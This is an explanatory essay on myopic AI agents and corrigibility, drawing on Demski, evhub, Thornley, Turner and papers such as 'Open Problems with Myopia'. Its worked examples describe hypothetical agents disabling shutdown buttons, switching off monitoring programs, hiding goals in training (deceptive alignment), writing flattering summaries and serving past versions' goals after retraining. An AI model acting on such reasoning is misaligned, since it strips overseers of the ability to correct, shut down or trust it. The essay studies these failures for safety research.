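The second robot is myopic only about its future objectives, and the third is myopic only in time. The second robot might also resist engineers who came to take out its battery. Removing the battery wouldn't change the robot's goal, so its myopia wouldn't keep it from foreseeing that the floors would be left dirty.

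### Partial agency

evhub describes a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the single question in front of it. He suggests implementing this with a stop gradient that keeps the agent's search from optimising anything beyond that question.

Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) treats this kind of myopia as one example of partial agency, in which an agent optimises through some channels of influence but not others. "Full agency" would mean using every available channel. Besides "myopia" and "stop gradient", Demski uses the word "directionality", because a partial agent adjusts one thing to fit another but not the reverse. For example, people change their beliefs to match the world, but they try to change the world when it falls short of their preferences. Demski also counts respecting an off button as partial agency.

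The game of chicken shows what a partial agent gives up. Two drivers race towards each other. Each loses 10 if they crash, and if only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If each driver takes the other's habits as fixed, they can settle into each going straight 10% of the time, with an average loss of 0.1 each. But if one driver were known to go straight 20% of the time, the other would always swerve, and the first would gain 0.2 on average. A myopic driver misses this gain because he chooses the best move against the other driver's habits without considering how his own habits shape them.

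Demski thinks ordinary training often produces this kind of restraint. Suppose a neural network is learning to answer a series of questions, and one part of it can make the second question easier by worsening the first answer. This loses 1 point on the first question and gains 5 on the second. Training credits the gain to the parts that produced the second answer, not to the part that made the question easier. Even if the manipulative part is one of ten that share the credit equally, it gets only 0.5, less than the 1 point lost, so training weakens it. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, explicitly tracks how an action helps later on. Demski adds that his argument does not rule out a single planner developing inside the network, since such a planner could receive all the credit.

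Wei Dai pointed out in a comment that this argument covers only influence from one question to the next. A capable network optimizing for a low error score could also tamper with the current question by overwriting the correct answer stored in the computer's memory. It would be myopic in time but would still be changing the world to fit its answer. Demski agreed and concluded that his three terms are not equivalent and that myopia may be the weaker condition.

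Abram Demski had assumed that agents would tend towards full agency and that attempts to prevent this would probably fail. In *Partial Agency*, he takes a different view, because learning usually consists of repeated attempts with feedback on each, which encourages some short-sightedness. He also suggests that nobody gets a partial agent by taking a full one and adding carefully balanced incentives. Utility indifference is an attempt to do just that, so if he is right, a myopic agent produced by training might be more natural than one with a correction term. But he calls the concept of partial agency "probably confused", and notes that it may be odd to call an agent partial merely because it prefers rewards now.

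### Decisions that disagree

Demski later proposed a more formal definition, based on the weight fₙ(i) that an agent gives to reward i when making decision n. For an agent with a discount factor of 0, fₙ(i) is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise. The agent would therefore give up any amount of the second reward for a little more of the first when making its first decision, but not when making its second. Demski calls an agent myopic if its decisions conflict in this way, so that no single set of weights on the rewards can represent them all.

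An agent that discounts steeply is not necessarily myopic by this definition. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the agent gives the second and third rewards weights of 0.5 and 0.25 when it makes its first decision, and weights of 1 and 0.5 when it makes its second. It values the second reward at twice the third both times, so it would accept the same trades between them at either decision.

An agent whose decisions at different times rest on conflicting preferences can end up with an outcome that it considers worse at every one of those times. Suppose a machine's operator counts today's output in full and each later day's output at half. On each of the first nine days of a ten-day job, he can service the machine, which reduces output by 2 units that day and adds 3 the next. Servicing today is worth −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 to him, so he puts it off every day. Yet on the first day he would value a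 plan to service the machine on all nine days at −2 + ½ × (8 × 1 + 3) = 3.5. On every later day he would also prefer following that plan to never servicing the machine. Demski describes myopia more broadly as refusing certain improvements of this sort.

The weights cannot express every kind of restraint. Suppose a forecaster has to predict whether a bank will fail. If it predicts failure, depositors will panic and the bank is certain to fail. If it predicts survival, the bank has a 70% chance of surviving. A forecaster that cares only about the accuracy of its present forecast will predict failure. It gives up nothing now for a later gain, so it is fully myopic in time, but it still changes the world to fit its forecast.

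### Myopic training and myopic cognition

The definitions so far mostly describe what an agent cares about, but researchers also use "myopic" to describe how an agent is trained. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, defines a myopic reinforcement learner as one trained to maximise the reward at the next time step, with a discount factor of γ = 0. He contrasts this with the cognitive property of not basing decisions directly on their long-term consequences. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses "myopia" only for the cognitive property, but says that nobody has yet defined it precisely.

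Even myopic training is hard to define. evhub has also used the term for training in which no human scores the model's output, such as when a program compares the output with a recorded human demonstration. One objection was that most reinforcement learning would then count as myopic, because programs usually provide the rewards.

An agent's discount factor doesn't determine whether it acts myopically either. If an overseer scores each action by the total reward it will eventually bring, an agent that maximises only its next score will choose the same actions as one that plans for the distant future. *Non-myopia stories* (2023) calls targets like this score implicitly non-myopic and credits the point to Ngo. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately combine short-sighted optimisation with approval from an overseer who looks further ahead.

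The conversion also works in the other direction. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s. A far-sighted agent will act like a myopic one that maximises M if it receives the reward

M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the second term is the discounted approval of the best action in the next situation. If the present action has an approval of 10, the best next action has one of 8 and γ = 0.9, the reward is 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. Adding the 7.2 that the agent can expect later brings the total back to 10. So the same behaviour can come from a training process that developers would call myopic or from one that they would not.

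evhub proposes a stricter test for myopic cognition, based on what the agent's goal is about. A goal about the state of the world can easily extend beyond the present question, and a goal about the agent's own experience might lead it to gather resources and run simulations of itself. evhub therefore wants the goal to concern only the agent's output, such as giving the answer a particular person would give, regardless of its effects. A commenter objected that any goal about the world can become a goal about outputs if the agent rates each output by its expected effects. evhub replied that he meant a goal that evaluates the output without considering its consequences.

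Myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition, because training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose developers reward a cleaning robot each night only for how clean the floors are that night. If nothing the robot does tonight affects any other night, a robot that has the goal of clean floors tonight will earn the same reward as one that has the goal of clean floors for ever, so training will not favour the first over the second.

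A choice between present and future reward can distinguish a myopic agent from a far-sighted one. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that can press a button to get a reward of 1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the present episode's reward would normally press it, while one that cares about later episodes would refrain. Myopic training rewards pressing, so it should favour the first agent. But evhub warns that a capable model might be "deceptively myopic rather than actually myopic". If a far-sighted agent understood that refraining would lead its developers to change its goal, it could press the button to keep that goal.

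Developers may use short episodes to create long-term goals on purpose. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that wants an AI to maximise its profit over the coming year. Training on many year-long episodes would take too long, so the developers might instead reward short-term behaviour they expect to raise the year's profit. If this works, the AI will have a goal that extends well beyond the episode. If it doesn't, the AI may learn to seek its developers' approval instead.

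## The argument from myopia to indifference

The cleaning robot that planned only until 6 p.m. had no reason to hide from engineers who were coming at midnight. Generalised, this becomes an argument that myopia makes an agent indifferent to correction, and therefore corrigible. For an agent with time-limited myopia, it goes:

1. Only outcomes within the agent's horizon affect its choice.
2. Correction changes only outcomes beyond the horizon.
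3. So the agent has no stake in whether people correct it.
4. An agent with no stake in correction does not resist it.
5. If the agent does not resist, people can correct it.

The third line follows from the first two, so the argument can fail at premises 1, 2, 4 or 5. Premise 1 nearly follows from how *Open Problems with Myopia* defines time-limited myopia. A system that its developers meant to be myopic may still act to influence the distant future, but the other premises have problems even if it never does.

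### From indifference to myopia, and back

In his 2019 post on stop gradients, evhub reasons in the opposite direction, starting from indifference and using it to build myopia. He wants a property that an overseer could verify by inspecting a model, that training could find without much difficulty, and that would make any well-performing model safe. Indifference to correction is not enough, because an indifferent agent can do a lot of harm before anyone stops it. He therefore wants to use stop gradients to make the agent myopic as well, hoping that myopia will prevent deceptive alignment.

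Other people argue from myopia to corrigibility. In a 2022 online discussion, one participant suggested that myopia is an exception to the view that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning. An agent that never gives up reward now for reward later has no reason to preserve itself, so it should let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown. Another participant replied that being myopic includes lacking such long-term motives, so a myopic agent must be at least as hard to build as an agent without them. This reply places the difficulty in premise 1, since someone still has to build a capable system that really is myopic, but it doesn't dispute the logic.

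*Corrigibility Transformation* also links myopia to corrigibility, saying that goals with a discount factor of 0 are "often corrigible at the cost of performance". It formally defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if proper updates could no longer change that goal. A goal with a discount factor of 0 automatically meets this definition when its reward depends only on the agent's surroundings, because changing the goal at the next step cannot alter the reward for the current step.

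### How much a patient agent will pay

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs. Somebody presses the shutdown button during the present step with probability q, in which case the agent earns nothing from the next step onward. The agent can disable the button now by giving up c units of reward. Assume that nobody will press the button after this step.

With a discount factor of γ, the rewards after the present step are worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which adds up to γ/(1 − γ). The agent therefore compares

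1 + (1 − q) × γ/(1 − γ) for leaving the button alone

with

1 − c + γ/(1 − γ) for disabling it.

The agent disables the button when qγ/(1 − γ) is greater than c. At γ = 0.9 it does so for any c below 9q, at γ = 0.5 for any c below q, and at γ = 0 for no positive c.

| Discount factor | Value of all later steps | Most it will pay if q = 10% | Disables at a cost of 0.5 if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
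| 0.99 | 99 | 9.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.025 | Never disables |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Never disables |

The last two rows look alike, but the agents they describe are not equally safe. If the next step offered a reward of 1,000, the agent with a factor of 0.2 would give up about 200q in reward to protect it, while the agent with a factor of 0 would still give up nothing.

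An agent with a fixed horizon, which counts ten steps equally and ignores everything afterwards, also has 9 to lose at the first step, so it will give up the same 9q as the agent with a discount factor of 0.9. But if the ten steps form an episode with a fixed end, the amount shrinks as the end approaches, to q at the ninth step and zero at the tenth. The agent then has no reason to resist if operators save their corrections for the end of the episode. The discounting agent never reaches such a point, because it always has the same future ahead of it.

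Thornley's third theorem about the shutdown problem gives a more general link between patience and resistance. He represents each history as a list of utilities, one per step, that ends early if somebody presses the button. An agent is minimally patient if, in at least one case, it would give up some utility e at an earlier step for a large enough gain later, and would turn down an extra e at the earlier step if the later loss were large enough. He proves that, in every such case, the agent will either give up e to avoid shutdown or forgo e to cause it.

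The proof compares two histories that match until one ends in shutdown. If the agent likes continuing at least as much as shutting down, it must like continuing with the worthwhile trade even more, so it will accept the loss of e to continue with that trade. If it prefers shutdown, it will turn down the extra e to avoid continuing. The proof requires that the agent's preferences be complete, transitive, and unaffected by what other options are available, and that the agent care only about its utility at each step and the time of the press.

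Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. He says that to be of much use, it should be willing to give up 50 facts now for 101 at the next step. If it is also indifferent between shutting down now and running for one more step without a discovery, it will give up 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. With ordinary discounting, this trade is worthwhile when 101γ is greater than 50, or γ is above about 0.495. At γ = 0.9, the agent would sacrifice 90 facts. At γ = 0, it is not minimally patient, so the theorem does not apply.

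The theorem therefore removes one obstacle for the myopic agent but doesn't prove that the agent is safe. Thornley calls training impatient agents a promising avenue, and suggests giving them more reward for facts they discover sooner. But he thinks agents with no patience at all would be nearly useless, and any patience makes an agent willing again to give up something now to manipulate the button. Designers would then have to know, for every method of manipulation the agent might find, whether it requires a greater sacrifice than the agent would make.

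### Corrections that arrive within the horizon

In the example, a press takes effect at the next step. If it instead takes effect immediately, before the agent collects its current reward, premise 2 fails. An agent with γ = 0 then expects a reward of 1 − q from leaving the button alone and 1 − c from disabling it, so it disables the button whenever q > c. For example, if the chance of a press is 10% and disabling the button reduces the reward by 0.05, the agent expects 0.9 from leaving it alone and gets 0.95 from disabling it.

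The proof of the impossibility theorem in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* contains the general rule that an optimal agent resists immediate shutdown whenever continuing has strictly higher value. This comparison also makes sense at a discount factor of 0, where the value of continuing is just the reward for the present step.

*Corrigibility Transformation* opens with an example of this form, though the paper presents it as a problem for agents in general. An AI starts an action that would be worth, say, 10 to it on completion, and a human who sees it begin wants to stop it. If the AI can ignore the request without losing any value, it does best to ignore it. Otherwise, it will give up 1 to unplug the off switch first, because this leaves it with 9 instead of 0. The game lasts only one action, so making the AI myopic would not change the result.

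Designers could satisfy premise 2 by letting corrections take effect only between steps. The formal definition in *Corrigibility Transformation* works this way, since an update changes the goal the agent has in the next state, and shutdown counts as a switch to the goal of shutting down. But an agent whose steps last an hour might then run for another hour after its operators pressed the button. Alternatively, designers could have the agent stop immediately and credit it with the reward it would have earned. This is utility indifference applied to one step, and one step's reward should be easier to estimate than the value of an entire future. But the agent might then manipulate the estimate, as the agent with the button-pressing arm did.

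A correction that comes later may still require preparations now. Engineers who want to retrain a model tonight may need to pause it this afternoon and inspect its work. If the pause reduces the model's reward for the afternoon by a fifth, the model has a reason to avoid the inspection, even if it is indifferent to the retraining.

Myopia about future objectives leads to a similar argument with a different weak point. An agent with this myopia is indifferent to edits to its goal, even those that engineers make in the middle of a task, but it still cares about keeping its battery. The argument therefore covers shutdown only if the operators shut the agent down by changing its goal.

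### Requests that the agent must carry out itself

Some corrections, such as cutting the power, don't need the agent's cooperation, but a request to stop does if the agent has to act on it. If an agent with a discount factor of 0 gets a reward of 1 for working through the current step and 0 for stopping, it will keep working. It will do the same at every later step, without ever having planned to stay on.

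A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), as Thorstad sets it out, concerns an agent that has the option to shut down in a situation unlike any in its training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training fixes the agent's behaviour only in situations it has visited, and that every reward function consistent with that behaviour is equally likely. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to produces a function that doesn't, provided the discount factor is high enough. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to shut down.

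Suppose the agent has four options. One is to shut down, and the others lead into a part of the world with 99 states, any of which the agent could stay in. A sufficiently patient agent wants to end up in the best of the 100 states, counting the one in which it is off. If the rewards are random, it shuts down 1 time in 100. A myopic agent compares only the four states it could reach next, so it shuts down 1 time in 4. Myopia makes shutdown more likely, but still not likely enough to rely on.

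Thorstad rejects the assumption behind the theorem. Modern models learn general features of situations, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino garden snake just because it has never encountered one. By the same reasoning, a model with enough experience of shutdown requests might comply with a new one. If he is right, both figures are too pessimistic. But the model would then obey because of what it had learned about requests, and its short horizon would have contributed little.

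### Ties

Premise 4 easily holds when resistance has some downside for the agent. Thornley observes that an agent has less time for its goal when it spends time on its shutdown button. He argues that such losses will not restrain a patient agent, which can recover them later. But even the smallest loss is enough to deter an agent that cares only about the present step.

Sometimes a myopic agent can interfere with oversight without lowering its score. For example, a coding assistant's answer might already earn the highest possible score, and adding a line that turns off a monitoring program might not change that. If the assistant chooses at random between the answers with and without the line, it leaves the monitor running half the time. After ten independent opportunities, the chance that it has never turned the monitor off is about 1 in 1,000. Having no reason to resist is therefore a weaker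 guarantee than it seemed in the argument, because the agent may still resist by chance.

A tie-breaking rule could be worse than choosing at random. Suppose a paperclip maker cares only about today and can hand its work to one of two successors. One will make ten paperclips today and then shut down, while the other will make ten a day for ever. The agent values both at ten paperclips, but the second may be the simpler program because it needs no instructions for stopping. If so, an agent that breaks ties in favour of simplicity would choose the successor that never stops. If leaving out those instructions also gave even a slight advantage today, there would be no tie, and any myopic agent would make the same choice. The compensation in utility indifference led to a similar failure with the construction machinery, though here the agent gives tomorrow no weight.

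The research on missing preferences contains a similar qualification. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* calls an agent neutral if it never gives anything up to make one length of run more likely than another. According to the paper, such an agent will not resist shutdown "given other plausible conditions". Neutrality alone does not rule out interference that requires no sacrifice.

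*Corrigibility Transformation* acknowledges the gap in a footnote. Its method does not strictly discourage the agent from preventing updates when it gives up nothing by doing so, so the paper advises operators to make sure the agent would have to give something up to disrupt their update channels. The method also gives the agent an explicit choice between accepting and rejecting updates, and breaks the tie with a small fixed bonus for accepting. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

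A similar bonus would help a simple myopic agent, but only with exact ties. If the agent earned an extra 0.01 for leaving the button's cable in place, but could sell its copper for 0.02 during the same step, it would take the cable. This would disable the button even though the agent has no interest in preventing a press.

### What the operators have to do by themselves

A myopic agent that never interferes may still be hard to correct. Like an indifferent agent, it neither plugs in a loose cable nor reports it. The myopic agent doesn't help because helping would reduce its reward for the present step, and the benefit would only come later.

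An agent can fail this way even without a bad goal. If it wanted only to please its owner during the next minute, it would leave the cable loose unless plugging it in would please her within that minute. A patient agent with the same concern for her might plug it in, knowing that she would need the button one day. Here, myopia removes a motive to help as well as the motive to resist.

Designers can encourage help by adding to the agent's present reward. If the agent loses 0.01 by reporting a fault and gains 0.05 for the report, it will report the fault. But if it can loosen the cable and report it within one step, losing 0.02 in total, it will do that too, for a net gain of 0.03. To prevent this, designers would have to make sure that the agent always loses more by causing a fault than it gains by reporting it, and think of each kind of fault in advance.

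Premise 5 also assumes that people know when and how to intervene. *Corrigibility Transformation* lists several ways this could fail for any agent that accepts updates. The agent may do permanent damage before an update arrives. Its work may be too hard for people to judge, so they cannot say what its new goal should be. Or society may come to depend so heavily on AI systems that shutting down harmful ones would do more harm than leaving them on. An agent that ignores everything beyond the present step has no reason to help people avoid these problems.

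### Harm inside the horizon, and the "wrong shape"

Abram Demski describes an agent with a one-second horizon that would use up the world's resources in half a second if that helped it. This agent can satisfy all five lines of the argument. It has no stake in what people do to it after the second is over, and they are free to correct it then, but there may be nothing left to save. Faster and more capable agents also need less time to do serious harm, so a horizon that was safe for one model may not be safe for its replacement.

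Demski wrote in the comments on evhub's post that he would generally rather get a system to do what people want than warp its utility function so that it loses interest in making trouble. Warping the function reminded him of AI boxing, the attempt to confine an AI to a sealed environment, because both require designers to guess how something smarter than they are will approach an obstacle.

Alexander Turner answered that this conflates two problems: people find it hard to specify what they want, and a slightly wrong specification leads to catastrophe rather than merely poor results. The second problem might have a simple solution even if the first does not. He compared some remedies to traffic cones in front of an oncoming car, and said others remove the reason to drive there at all. Myopia seems to be a mix of the two. It removes the agent's reason to pursue outcomes beyond the horizon,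 and no amount of intelligence will restore that reason, but it does nothing about outcomes within the horizon.

Turner nevertheless had his own objection to myopia, which he said "has the wrong shape". In his view, deceptive alignment arises because a model gains by building up power and defecting later. He proposed targeting that gain directly by having the model pursue its objective but penalise itself for becoming more able to achieve it. He expected this to reduce the model's capabilities less than myopia would, because the model could still plan ahead. He was unsure whether the model's successors would inherit the penalty.

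David Krueger worried that designers would have to balance the objective against the penalty correctly. Turner replied that they need only a rough idea of how much useful plans achieve, and a lower bound on how much more impact a catastrophe has than a reasonable plan. For instance, a useful plan might gain 10 and raise the agent's power by 2, while a catastrophic plan gains 100 and raises it by 1,000. With a penalty of w per unit of power, the plans are worth 10 − 2w and 100 − 1,000w. If designers can measure power, they have a wide range of penalties to choose from, because any w between 0.1 and 5 makes only the useful plan worthwhile.

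evhub replied that the answer depends on what the model is for. If it is supposed to learn human values and act on them, myopia would make it much less capable, and Turner's penalty might be better. He had in mind a different scheme called amplification, in which developers train a model to imitate a human who can consult the model itself. Here a far-sighted model has an incentive to do badly. If it answers the human's questions with a blank page, the human has to work alone and becomes easier to predict, so the model's later scores improve. A myopic model just matches the human as closely as it can.

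His reply defends myopia for one kind of training, but Turner's complaint still applies to agents that must act in the world over long periods. Turner's penalty has an advantage for those agents because it applies at any time scale, including Demski's half second. Whether it would also stop an agent from disabling its off switch depends on what it compares the agent's power with. Disabling the switch leaves the agent with more power than it would have after a shutdown, but no more than it had a moment earlier.

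### Deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training so it can keep a different goal and pursue it later. evhub argues that a myopic model would not do this, because it has nothing to gain from cooperating now and defecting later.

Suppose a model could pursue its own goal openly during training. This is worth 3 to it now, but its developers would then notice and train the goal away. If it instead behaves as they wish, it gets 1 now, keeps its goal, and gets 10 at the next step, once they have deployed it. With a discount factor of γ, pretending is worth 1 + 10γ, which is more than 3 when γ is greater than 0.2. If the opportunity after deployment were worth 1,000, γ would only have to be greater than 0.002. Only a model with γ = 0 shows its real goal however much it could gain later, which gives the developers a chance to correct it.

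This corollary is more secure than the argument for shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes deceptive alignment as a way of avoiding goal updates, so the same premises apply, with an update to the network as the correction. Developers normally compute this update from rewards the model has already earned, so the update cannot change those rewards, and premise 2 holds almost automatically for a model that cares only about its present reward. Developers also make the update from outside, so the model does not have to carry out a request, keep a button working or report a fault.

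evhub claims only that myopia would "at least" prevent deceptive alignment, and says that it cannot guarantee acceptable behaviour by itself. A myopic model may have learned the wrong goal for the question in front of it, one that happened to match the right goal throughout training. It would not be hiding anything, but it could still behave badly when it met an unfamiliar question. To catch such cases he would add adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it on them. He would also give the model only tasks that are safe to do well, and he offers amplification as a candidate. With all this in place, he thinks that verifying myopia "might be sufficient" to deal with the remaining risk that a model's goal differs from the one its developers trained it on.

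A myopic model can also be dishonest without planning to defect later. If an overseer reads only the model's summary of its work, the model has a reason to write a misleadingly flattering one whenever that raises its present score.

Verifying myopia is the hard part, because a deceptive model that only appears myopic would also behave well in tests. Myopia protects against deceptive alignment only if the model becomes myopic before it acquires a long-term goal worth hiding, or if the overseer can look inside the model and find the stop gradient.

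## How myopic agents can still act for the future

The argument from myopia to indifference assumes that only outcomes within an agent's horizon affect its choices. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives several reasons to doubt that this limit makes an agent behave short-sightedly, even at a discount factor of 0. The agent may still have reasons within its horizon to act as a far-sighted agent would.

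Most of the cases use the button described earlier, which is unrelated to shutdown. Pressing it adds 1 to the current episode's reward and subtracts 10 from the next episode's. Xu and evhub treat not pressing as a stand-in for deceptive alignment, because an agent that doesn't press gives up reward now for more reward later. They therefore want an agent that reliably presses the button, as a myopic agent normally would.

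One commenter objected that an action in one episode does not normally affect the reward in another. The reply was that the example is an intentional exception, designed to expose far-sightedness that would otherwise stay hidden.

### Agents that reason alike

Suppose a separate agent acts in each episode and wants only its own reward. It gets 1 if it presses a button and loses 10 if its predecessor pressed it. Each agent gets 1 − 10 = −9 if they all press the button and 0 if none of them do.

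An agent that considers only what its action causes still prefers to press, because its predecessor has already pressed or refrained, and pressing now adds 1 either way. But if the agents all reason in the same way and know this, the present agent can infer that its predecessor made the same choice it is making. Choosing on this basis is called superrationality. The agent expects −9 in its own episode if it presses and 0 if it refrains, so it refrains, even though it cares nothing about its successor.

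The agents don't have to reason identically. An agent gives up 1 by refraining, and each percentage point by which refraining lowers its estimate of the chance that its predecessor pressed is worth 0.1 to it. It therefore refrains if doing so lowers that estimate by more than 10 percentage points.

The reasoning is weaker if the agents know their place in the line. The first agent has no predecessor, so it gains 1 by pressing and nothing by refraining. If the second agent knows that the first will press for this reason, it learns nothing about the first agent's choice from its own, so it presses as well. The third can reason the same way about the second, and so on down the line.

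In training, each update turns one version of a model into the next. A version with a goal to hide might reason that it exists only because earlier versions hid that goal, and that if it hides the goal, they probably did too. So a superrational model might hide its goal even at a discount factor of 0. Xu and evhub are unsure what the model would gain by doing so. It might value existing, which a large update would threaten, or reaching deployment, which is unlikely for any one version but could be very valuable.

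### Not knowing which step it is

Suppose that pressing the button takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, instead of from the next agent. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses the button. An agent that assigns probability p to being past step 1,000 expects 1 − 10p from pressing, so it refrains if p is more than 10%. If it thinks it is equally likely to be at any of 1,100 steps, p is about 9% and it presses. With 1,200 steps, p is about 17% and it refrains.

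The agent wants reward only for its present step but doesn't know which step that is. Xu and evhub call this anthropic uncertainty. It requires no assumption about how other agents reason.

The idea has also been applied to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Alice and Bob care only about their own immediate rewards. In the second version of the game, there is a 50% chance that they get the rewards they would have got if they had swapped choices.

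| Choices | Rewards for Alice and Bob, no swap | Expected rewards with a 50% chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Alice cooperates, Bob defects | −1, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Alice defects, Bob cooperates | 2, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both defect | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

Without a swap, if Bob cooperates, Alice gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets −1 whatever she does. With a swap, she does better by cooperating, whatever Bob does. If the chance of a swap is s, defecting against a cooperator gives her 2 − 3s on average, so she does better by cooperating, which gives her 1, when s is more than one third. Xu and evhub compare this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair rules because they don't know what place in society they will have.

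They suggest that a model which cannot tell training from deployment might be deceptive for a similar reason, but uncertainty alone does not seem to be enough. In the button example, the agent's own press may lower the reward for the step it is in. Pretending in training only helps at a later step, and a model already in deployment gains nothing by pretending now. For uncertainty alone to produce deception, pretending would have to raise the reward for the present step, whether that step was in training or deployment.

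A commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), a post by Adam Shimi and evhub, imagined a hostile agent causing this on purpose by simulating 1,000 copies of a myopic agent and rewarding them for an action the hostile agent wants. Suppose that leaving a monitoring program on is worth 10 to the original, and that each copy gets 1 for switching it off. If the myopic agent thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, it expects about 0.01 from leaving the monitor on and almost 1 from switching it off. The original therefore switches off the real monitor, even though only the copies get the reward for doing so.

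### Deferring to an earlier version

In a counterfactual mugging, an agent has to decide whether to pay when paying can no longer help it. But somebody predicted its decision, and would have treated the agent better in other circumstances if they had expected it to pay.

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes an environment with two buttons. STOP gives the agent a reward of 1 and ends the environment. DEFERENCE takes 1 from the agent and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. An agent that already exists gets 2 more reward by pressing STOP. But the previous agent may have simulated its successor to decide whether to let it exist, and it would want a successor that presses DEFERENCE. The present agent might be inside that simulation, in which case pressing DEFERENCE raises its chance of existing.

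In the example, an agent that defers gets −1 and one that never exists gets nothing, so what the agent should do also depends on the value v it puts on existing. If its predecessor predicts perfectly, being the kind of agent that defers is worth v − 1 and being the kind that stops is worth 0, so deferring is better only if v is greater than 1. A myopic agent that wants reward and is indifferent to existing would not defer.

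Xu and evhub thought that such cases might be unlikely if one agent had to simulate another, but that an agent could perhaps predict its successor's actions without simulating it. They worried that a newly deployed model might serve the values of its past versions, especially if it could partially do so while giving up little.

This would undermine correction even if nobody resisted it. Suppose engineers retrain the cleaning robot to trim hedges. The new robot might leave some hedges untrimmed to clean a few floors, because it reasons that the old robot would otherwise have avoided the retraining. The old goal would then still influence the robot's behavior after the correction.

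### Goals that fit any behaviour

An agent can be myopic about any goal. If its goal is not to press the button, it refrains at every step without considering the future. For every possible sequence of actions, however devious, there is a myopic goal that produces it. Given a record of everything an agent did, we can define a goal that scores 1 at each step for the recorded action and 0 for any other. An agent that cares only about its present score will then repeat the whole sequence. Myopia alone therefore never shows that an agent is safe.

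A less artificial case is a myopic model whose goal at each step is to do well in training. Xu and evhub consider this model unsafe, even though it performs well in training. They doubt that such goals will matter in practice, because this goal seems more complicated than most reasonable training objectives and they expect no series of small improvements in performance to lead to it. Their argument relies on which goals training tends to produce, and myopia plays no part in it.

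Imitation raises a similar problem, because a myopic agent that imitates a person will consider the long-term consequences of its actions whenever that person would. When a commenter raised this, Shimi replied that the imitator uses such reasoning only to work out what the person would do next, and that it adds no deception of its own. That is reassuring if the person is honest, but an agent that accurately imitates someone who would sabotage his replacement will also sabotage its own.

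A myopic agent that imitates people may also imitate them badly. Xu and evhub imagine an agent that sees somebody buy paperclips, concludes that people tend to acquire them, and converts the universe into paperclips.

### A "dumb decision theory"

Xu and evhub attribute most of these failures to agents being "too smart". Under some decision theories, such as updateless and functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if setting a policy for every situation in which somebody might run or predict its reasoning. Such agents refrain from pressing the button and pay in counterfactual muggings. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore proposes a "dumb decision theory" with five properties and compares it with causal decision theory, which counts only what an action would cause.

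| Property | Failure it prevents | Does causal decision theory have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Defects against copies of itself | Refraining because other agents reason alike | Yes |
| Cheats on deals that agents reach only by predicting each other | Refraining as part of a trade across episodes | Yes |
| Never reasons about which agent or step it might be | Refraining in case the penalty falls on itself | Perhaps |
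| Never pays in a counterfactual mugging | Deferring to an earlier version | Yes |
| Never becomes or creates an agent that lacks these properties | Losing the other four | No |

Newcomb's problem shows why the last property is difficult. A reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing $1,000. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes, because its choice cannot change what is in them, and it ends up with $1,000. But if the agent learns about the game before the predictor examines it, it can gain an extra $999,000 by rewriting itself as an agent that leaves the open box.

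A short horizon gives some protection here, because an agent that cares only about the present step won't rewrite itself for a game whose prize arrives next week. But it will rewrite itself if the examination and the prize both fall within the step, and the rewritten agent will still exist after the step ends.

The third property may be harder to specify than it looks. One commenter pointed out that an agent could be certain of who it is and also certain that it is in a simulation. Designers would have to make it believe something closer to "I live on an original planet, and no other intelligence arranged its inhabitants." The commenter doubted that anyone could shape an AI's beliefs so precisely, and expected the project to be about as hard as alignment. He also doubted a suggested fix, having the agent plan using only the most probable model of the world. This would help an agent that thinks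 it might be in a simulation, but not one that thinks it probably is.

The same commenter felt "a sense of doom" about controlling AIs by keeping them dumb in some ways as they became more capable in others. The respondent answered that such an agent need not be dumb by its own standards, since it would see agents that honour these deals as giving up utility for nothing. But the respondent also admitted that updateless agents would do better in the decision problems that agents actually face, which is why a causal agent might rewrite itself.

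### What current training rewards

A 2026 comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that training already produces several of these properties, so nobody has to design them all by hand. Policy-gradient methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, make an action more likely if it received more reward than expected. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting brings more reward whatever the other player does, so these methods reinforce it. The commenter expects the same in counterfactual muggings and in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that she will pay him once she is safe. She decides whether to pay after the rescue, when paying can only lower her reward.

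The result would change if developers selected whole policies instead of reinforcing single actions. In the button environment, always pressing earns about −9 per episode and never pressing earns 0, so a method that compares total scores and copies the higher-scoring policy will favour not pressing. A method that reinforces each action by the reward for its own episode will favour pressing.

The commenter was less confident about the other two properties. Training may do little to stop an agent from acting on the belief that it is in a simulation, because the actions the simulator would reward will usually be the ones training rewards too. An agent that reasons for long enough may also adopt long-term values and rewrite itself.

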